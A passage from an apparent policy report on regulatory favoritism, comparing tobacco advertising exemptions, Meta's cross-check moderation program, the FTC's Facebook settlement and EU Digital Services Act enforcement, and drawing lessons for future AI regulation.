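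Ecclestone met Prime Minister Tony Blair on October 16, 1997. Within hours of the meeting, Blair demanded a change of policy, according to government papers described in History News Network's *Secret papers reveal Tony Blair's F1 tobacco deal*. Eight days later his office wrote that Britain should seek "a permanent exemption for Formula One", as the racing site Pitpass reports. The donation became public in November, after the government had announced the exemption.

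Blair admitted to parliament that there was "an appearance of conflict of interest" (Hansard, 1997). He said the government had decided to exempt Formula One and then seek a worldwide voluntary agreement, so that races broadcast to British viewers from abroad would face some restriction. The party returned the money on the advice of Patrick Neill, who chaired the official committee on standards in public life. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect favoritism, but it cannot show what Blair would have done without the donation.

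Delamothe (1997), in *UK government fails its first test on public health*, warned that the exemption also jeopardized the best chance yet of banning tobacco advertising throughout the European Union.

According to the anti-smoking charity ASH, the scandal forced the government to drop the exemption. Parliament passed the Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act in 2002, and the ban on tobacco advertising at sporting events took effect in 2005. Formula One lost its permanent exemption but had nearly eight more years of tobacco advertising. It also kept some influence, since The Independent later reported that Blair had secretly approved a concession on broadcasts of foreign races.

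### Philip Morris and menthol

In the United States, critics charged that an entire law, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, favored Philip Morris, the country's largest cigarette maker. They nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after the company's main brand. The act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate tobacco products. Philip Morris supported it, while rivals including R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it.

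The nickname had some basis. Limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the market leader. Products on the market by February 15, 2007 could also stay on sale without the approval that most new products needed. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) cites internal documents showing that Philip Morris had planned for FDA regulation for more than a decade. It argues that even a perfect law would have benefited the company by preserving the status quo.

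But the Act also required large graphic warnings, restricted marketing to young people and let the FDA order companies to remove harmful ingredients. A law can help the largest company it regulates and still protect the public, as defenders of Anthropic's proposals could point out. Glantz and colleagues' better objection is that health groups settled for too little. Negotiators had agreed on the main terms years earlier, when they expected a Congress and president less sympathetic than those in office when the Act passed.

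The clearest concession was on menthol. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act banned cigarette flavors such as strawberry and chocolate but left menthol alone. The FDA's advisers later concluded that menthol makes smoke less harsh and is associated with more people starting to smoke. *Assessment of Menthol and Nonmenthol Cigarette Consumption in the US* (Delnevo, Giovenco and Villanti, 2020) reports that about 87 percent of Black smokers and 53 percent of young smokers used menthol cigarettes.

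*The proposed rule of the FDA banning menthol as a characterizing flavor* (Romeo-Stuppy, 2022) attributes the menthol exception to industry lobbying. Lorillard opposed the Act but sold Newport, the leading menthol brand, so the exception can't be explained simply as Philip Morris securing an advantage over its rivals. The exception has survived several attempts to end it. In 2013, nineteen health organizations petitioned the FDA to ban menthol cigarettes, and in 2020 several groups sued to force an answer. The FDA proposed a ban in April 2022, but the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

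### Article 5.3

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, the treaty that ended the Dutch exemption, is also meant to prevent such favors. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests. Officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulation, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) summary of the guidelines. Under the guidelines, governments should also keep anyone employed by the industry off committees that set health policy.

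The American Act gives the industry three nonvoting seats on the FDA's 12-member tobacco advisory committee. Glantz and colleagues say this violates Article 5.3. The seats do conflict with the guidelines, but the United States had signed the treaty without ratifying it, so the article did not bind Congress.

Governments that have ratified the treaty often do little to follow the article. STOP's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025), compiled by an industry watchdog, surveyed 100 countries and found that many governments did not sufficiently resist tobacco companies. Interviews reported by WHO (2026) suggest that the article is especially weak where campaign groups must do most of the enforcement. In Nigeria, campaigners faced legal harassment and threats to their safety.

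The best evidence that Article 5.3 can work comes from the Netherlands. Willemsen and Been (2022), in *Accelerating tobacco control at the national level with the Smoke-free Generation movement*, name stricter adherence to Article 5.3 as a crucial reason why the country introduced higher tobacco taxes, plain packaging and other measures in 2020 and 2021. But a new anti-smoking movement was growing at the same time, and one country's history cannot show how much each contributed. Article 5.3 also restrains officials rather than companies, so it could not have stopped tobacco companies from advising rebellious bar owners.

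An equivalent rule for AI would make it harder for regulators to get the technical information they need. Health officials can learn how dangerous cigarettes are without help from tobacco companies, but AI regulators learn much of what they know from developers. A government could still disclose its meetings with developers and keep their employees off bodies that decide on penalties without losing that information.

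### Which laws lost compliance or support

| Case | Compliance | Support | Fate of the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Dutch bars | Fell when fines stopped, then recovered | Public support for smoking bans grew | Ended in 2014 |
| One-room German pubs | Many owners defied the first bans | Bavarian voters chose a stricter ban | Became law in most states |
| Formula One | Not tested, because the ban was not yet in force | The ban survived the scandal | Dropped, though the ban came years later |
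| Menthol cigarettes | No evidence that makers of banned flavors disobeyed | Health groups campaigned for a stricter law | Survived |

None of these laws clearly lost public support because of an exemption, and people can apparently keep supporting a rule even when they see it broken. In the Netherlands, the share of people in favor of smoking bans in restaurants nearly doubled between 2003 and 2013, according to the Trimbos Institute, although many bars ignored the ban for much of that time.

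How suspicious an exemption looked had little to do with how long it lasted. The Formula One exemption collapsed quickly because it was only a government policy, which ministers could abandon with an announcement. Congress wrote the menthol exception into a statute, so removing it requires either a new law or years of work by the FDA. A favor to an AI developer would likewise be easiest to reverse before it became law.

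An AI law could create the same problem as the smoking exemptions for bars. Suppose it let developers skip an outside audit if they built a secure testing facility that cost $50 million. Every developer would have that option, but only the largest could afford it, just as only larger bars could build smoking rooms. Small developers would have a good argument that the law was unfair. Legislators could respond by requiring the audit for everyone, as Bavarian voters did with the smoking ban, or by exempting small developers too, as most German states did with small pubs.

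## Unequal enforcement in social media

Like a government, Facebook writes rules, looks for violations and punishes them. For years it was more lenient with celebrities, politicians and business partners than with everyone else. Because of leaked documents, outsiders know much more about this special treatment than they do about any AI regulator.

### How cross-check worked

The company, now called Meta, started the program in 2013. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* explains that the company wanted to avoid removing harmless posts by mistake, especially when an error would affect many followers or annoy a business partner. Mistakes were a real problem because Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, according to the *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* by the Oversight Board, a group of outsiders that Meta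 set up to review its decisions about content. Even with 99 percent accuracy, Meta would have made a million mistakes a day.

When software or a reviewer flagged an ordinary user's post, Meta normally removed it or covered it with a warning. A post from an account on the cross-check list stayed up, fully visible, while it went through as many as five reviews:

1. Software or a human reviewer flags the post.
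2. A regional team that knows the language and the country examines it.
3. The Early Response Team examines it. This is the first team that can order its removal.
4. That team may consult policy, communications and legal staff.
5. In rare cases, Meta's senior leaders decide.

If anyone in steps 2 to 5 found no violation, the review ended and the post stayed up. The Early Response Team could also excuse a post that technically broke a rule, for example because it was newsworthy. Only about 0.01 percent of all flagged content reached reviewers who could make such exceptions through cross-check, but Meta could not remove a post from a listed account until it had reached them. Listed users therefore had slower enforcement and, in practice, more flexible rules.

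The reviews took more than five days on average and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that most people see a post soon after it is published, so by the time reviewers removed a post, it had usually reached most of its audience.

After criticism of the list, Meta added a second route in 2021 and 2022 that was open to any user. An algorithm picked out flagged posts that seemed likely to be mistakes or likely to reach many people. The two routes still differed:

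| | Listed account | Any other account |
|---|---|---|
| Second review | Guaranteed | Only if the algorithm picks the post and reviewers have time |
| If nobody gets to the post | It stays up | Meta removes it or adds a warning after two to four days |
| Review by staff who can make exceptions | Guaranteed before removal | Rare |

Reviewers found that 70 to 80 percent of the posts they reviewed on the second route broke no rule. If the posts they did not review were similar, at least 70 percent of Meta's actions against them were wrong. That error rate would have given ordinary users good reason to feel unfairly treated, even if no celebrity had escaped a penalty.

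The number of listed accounts is uncertain. Election Law Blog quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the program covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Meta reported about 660,000 users and entities for October 16, 2021. The company had tightened the program in between, and the two figures may not count the same thing. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account to the list.

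Journalists and human rights defenders were also eligible, but Meta had no systematic way of finding them. It selected businesses partly by how much they spent or earned on its platforms. The United States and Canada, Meta's most lucrative market per user, had 9 percent of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 20 percent of the listed accounts and 42 percent of the posts sent for review because of the list.

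### What the company told its Board

The Board first heard of cross-check in 2021, while reviewing Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. Facebook did not mention the program when it referred the case, and described it only after the Board asked whether Trump's account had received different treatment. Even then, the company said cross-check applied only to a "small number" of cases (Hou, 2021, *Facebook oversight board rebukes company over VIP program*).

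In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. A confidential company review had called Facebook's special treatment of listed users "a breach of trust" and said that "these people can violate our standards without any consequences". Some listed users could avoid a penalty by deleting an offending post within 24 hours. The Oversight Board concluded that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming".

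The best-known case involved Neymar, a Brazilian soccer star who posted intimate images of another person without their consent. The post stayed online for over a day and received 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed a backlog of reviews. It later admitted to the Oversight Board that it had only removed the content, although the normal penalty was to disable the account. After that decision, Meta announced a deal for Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook. The deal makes favoritism easy to suspect, though it may not have influenced the decision.

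Neymar's case does not show how Meta treated listed users in general. When the Board asked whether they received lighter penalties than other users, Meta replied that it had no statistically significant data and knew of no research on the question. The leak proved that Meta gave some users special treatment, but nobody outside the company can say how much lighter their penalties were.

### What Meta changed

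The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations to Meta in December 2022. It asked Meta to separate people whose speech mattered for human rights from those the company protected for business reasons, and to publish the criteria for both groups. It also asked Meta to hide seriously harmful posts while reviewing them and to stop protecting business partners who kept breaking the rules.

Meta agreed to carry out 11 of the recommendations in full and 15 in part, said it would study one, and rejected five. The rejected recommendations included publicly labeling the accounts of politicians and business partners on the list, and reporting how many views posts gained before Meta found they broke its rules. Meta argued that labels would make the accounts targets for false reports, and worried that drawing attention to a user's protected status could lead to more harmful content. The second concern is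 about deterrence, because it assumes that some people would take advantage of lighter enforcement if they knew about it.

By mid-2023 Meta had cleared its backlog of posts from listed accounts. For 90 percent of cases, reaching a final decision took 96 percent less time than in the second half of 2022, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. Meta had also made a 55 percent cut to a separate list of accounts that were automatically exempt from particular rules. These changes dealt with much of the harm the Board had described, but the main list remained.

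Some of the progress has since stalled. In late 2024 Meta began expanding cross-check to protect more users from mistakes, and moved its regional teams to the final stage of review. It then went back to "assessing feasibility" on two promises, to have independent specialists choose who goes on the list and to search regularly for accidental exemptions. In March 2025 it asked the Board how to extend the program further. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) states that, as a result, Meta invested more in a system that can send a post back to several reviewers and follow the majority. The system selects posts by features such as how widely they have spread, so unknown users can benefit too.

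Some advertisers also received special treatment. In 2023, Meta had human reviewers check content from some customers who spent more than $1,500 a day instead of letting software penalize it, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta gave special content moderation treatment to top advertisers*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. GRIP's *Meta defends using "guardrails" to protect its high spending advertisers* reports Meta's reply that the practice was public knowledge and did not give big spenders free rein.

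### Whether ordinary users broke more rules

Nobody appears to have measured whether ordinary users broke more rules after learning about cross-check. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) assumes rather than shows that users who consider moderation unjust are likely to stop following the rules.

Meta could study whether news of cross-check affected how often users broke its rules, since it knows who opened or shared articles about the program in September 2021. Its researchers could compare those users' violations before and after with those of similar people who had not seen the news. Meta's main public measure would not reveal an effect because it estimates the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. That share could fall even as violations rose if software found the posts sooner.

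The closest evidence is about how people react to their own punishment. *Social media governance* (Tyler, Katsaros et al., 2021) studied Facebook users whose posts the company had removed. Those who thought the process was fair were less likely to break the rules again. In a second study, users who received information about the rules in the week after a removal also posted less new content that violated them.

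Like surveys about the police, the first result cannot show that a sense of unfairness caused the later violations. The second result may have little to do with fairness. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* describes a survey in which nearly half of the respondents said they hadn't known the rule they broke. Someone who didn't know that Facebook forbids a certain kind of photograph will probably stop posting it once told, whatever she thinks of the company.

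Research on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run thousands of separate communities, supports a similar conclusion. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling et al., 2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators removed their posts. Only 18 percent agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37 percent did not understand the reason for it. Users who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

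*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) then examined behavior, using 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation for a post's removal had lower odds of having another post removed later. Explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from automated accounts, which suggests that the information mattered more than any sense of personal respect. But moderators chose when to explain, and they may have done so mostly for users who seemed willing to learn. The study's statistical adjustments could not fully rule that out.

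None of this research tests favoritism. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,487 people who had broken Twitter's rules, but this study, too, was about how people respond to enforcement against themselves. A user who reads that Neymar kept his account has lost nothing and has received no explanation to judge.

### Political bias and unequal outcomes

Complaints that platforms favor one political side are much more common than complaints that they favor celebrities. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 73 percent of US adults thought it likely that social media companies intentionally censor political views they object to, including 90 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats.

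The suspicion has a factual basis, because Twitter did suspend more conservatives. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 presidential election. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Trump and half had shared one supporting Joe Biden. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

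But the Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. Because the people who rate news sites may themselves lean left, Mosleh and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans, and then with ratings from Republicans alone. The difference remained, and they found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries.

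A neutral rule can produce very unequal results. Suppose a platform suspends everyone who shares more than ten links a month to sites that both parties consider unreliable. If 20 percent of one party's supporters and 5 percent of the other's do this, the platform will suspend the first party's supporters at four times the rate of the second's, even if it doesn't know anyone's politics.

The study does not prove that Twitter was neutral. Users' political support and their sharing of poor sources were so closely correlated that the data cannot show which of them, if either, led to the suspensions. A platform could also adopt a rule against misinformation because it expects the rule to affect one side more. To detect bias in enforcement, researchers would have to compare users from both sides who had done the same thing.

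Belief in bias does not seem to depend much on who is in charge. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, promising more freedom of speech, and restored many suspended accounts, including Trump's. This should have reassured Republicans, but when Pew asked about censorship again in early 2024, 93 percent of them thought it likely, slightly more than in 2020. The share had risen to 74 percent among Democrats and 83 percent overall. The question covered all social media companies, so Republicans may have been thinking of Facebook and Democrats of Musk's Twitter.

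The belief that enforcement is unfair has had consequences, even though the evidence for it is ambiguous. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's fact-checking program in the United States, saying the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Suspicion thus contributed to weaker enforcement, as it did in Dutch bars, although Zuckerberg also had reasons to please the incoming president.

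### The $5 billion settlement

Governments that regulate platforms face the same suspicions that platforms face from users. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order. The FTC accused it of deceiving users about their control over their personal information. Facebook also had to set up a privacy committee on its board, and Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally every quarter.

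Facebook's penalty was almost 20 times the largest any government had previously imposed for a privacy violation. It equaled about 9 percent of the company's 2018 revenue, a far larger share than a single maximum fine under California's AI law would be for a company that size. Yet many people saw it as a favor. Facebook's share price had risen when the amount leaked, perhaps because investors had feared something worse.

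The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that it left Facebook's business model unchanged and gave the company's executives broad immunity for past conduct. The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, would have taken Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. The majority replied that a court would probably have ordered less and taken years to do so.

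Both sides had a point. The majority compared the settlement with the likely result of a trial, and by that standard the settlement was strict. The dissenters asked whether it would change Facebook's behavior. Much like critics of the HSBC agreement, they also objected to the immunity it gave individuals. A small company's founder might not have received such immunity, but nobody has shown this by comparing similar cases.

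In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had also failed to comply fully with the new order, and had misled parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app. Meta disputed the allegations. If they are correct, even a record penalty did not secure full compliance.

### Europe's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they create for society, submit to audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission, which also enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, can fine violators up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

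Most of the services above the threshold are American, so American officials accuse the EU of targeting their country's companies. This resembles the argument about Twitter's suspensions. The threshold is based on the number of users, regardless of a company's nationality. TikTok and AliExpress, which have Chinese owners, also exceed it, as does the German fashion retailer Zalando. An unequal outcome is to be expected when most of the largest platforms come from one country. Legislators may still have liked the threshold partly because few European companies would reach it.

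The European Commission fined X €120 million on December 5, 2025, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about whether X had verified an account, that X's advertising archive was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers. The same day, the Commission closed a case over TikTok's advertising archive without a fine because TikTok had promised binding changes.

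The Commission's treatment of X and TikTok is weak evidence of bias against American companies. X paid a fine and Chinese-owned TikTok did not, but TikTok had offered to fix the problem, while X had fought the charges. The Commission had also found more kinds of violation at X. The evidence would be stronger if the Commission had refused similar promises from X.

Other critics thought the Commission had been too lenient. Its decision on X had taken two years, and the *New York Times* had reported in April 2025 that the Commission was considering a penalty of more than $1 billion. The smaller fine could reflect American pressure or the narrow scope of the decision, which left open a separate investigation into illegal content and disinformation.

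The Trump administration applied this pressure publicly. Trump had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine "an attack on all American tech platforms". Later in December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pushing American platforms to censor speech. One of them was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the act.

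The Commission continued its enforcement despite the threats. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexualized images that its Grok chatbot had generated, and in February it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. It is unclear from these steps whether the threats led officials to choose milder penalties or slower timetables. An AI regulator that fined an American developer would probably face the same pressure, and observers would have the same difficulty judging its effect.

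### Which view the record supports

Social media best supports the view that people who perceive favoritism want stricter rules, though the evidence is historical, not experimental. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could moderate posts, after conservatives complained of censorship. These laws were strict toward the companies but would have forced them to leave more content up. Someone who wants stricter regulation of a platform may therefore want weaker enforcement of the platform's own rules. Likewise, a voter who thinks AI developers build political bias into their chatbots might support a tough law that does not improve safety.

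Florida's law was meant to stop favoritism, but it exempted companies that owned a large theme park in the state, which protected Disney. Legislators repealed the exemption the next year, during a quarrel with the company.

Cross-check partly supports the view that different treatment can be fair. Extra review is easy to defend for a journalist in a war zone, whose posts software is especially likely to misread, but much harder to defend for an advertiser. Meta put both on one list and kept the criteria private. Its conduct fits fairly well with the view that penalties and profit determine what firms do, since it protected the customers who brought in money and made its largest reforms after the leak embarrassed it.

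The view that favoritism weakens obedience remains untested here, although Meta has had the data to test it since 2021.
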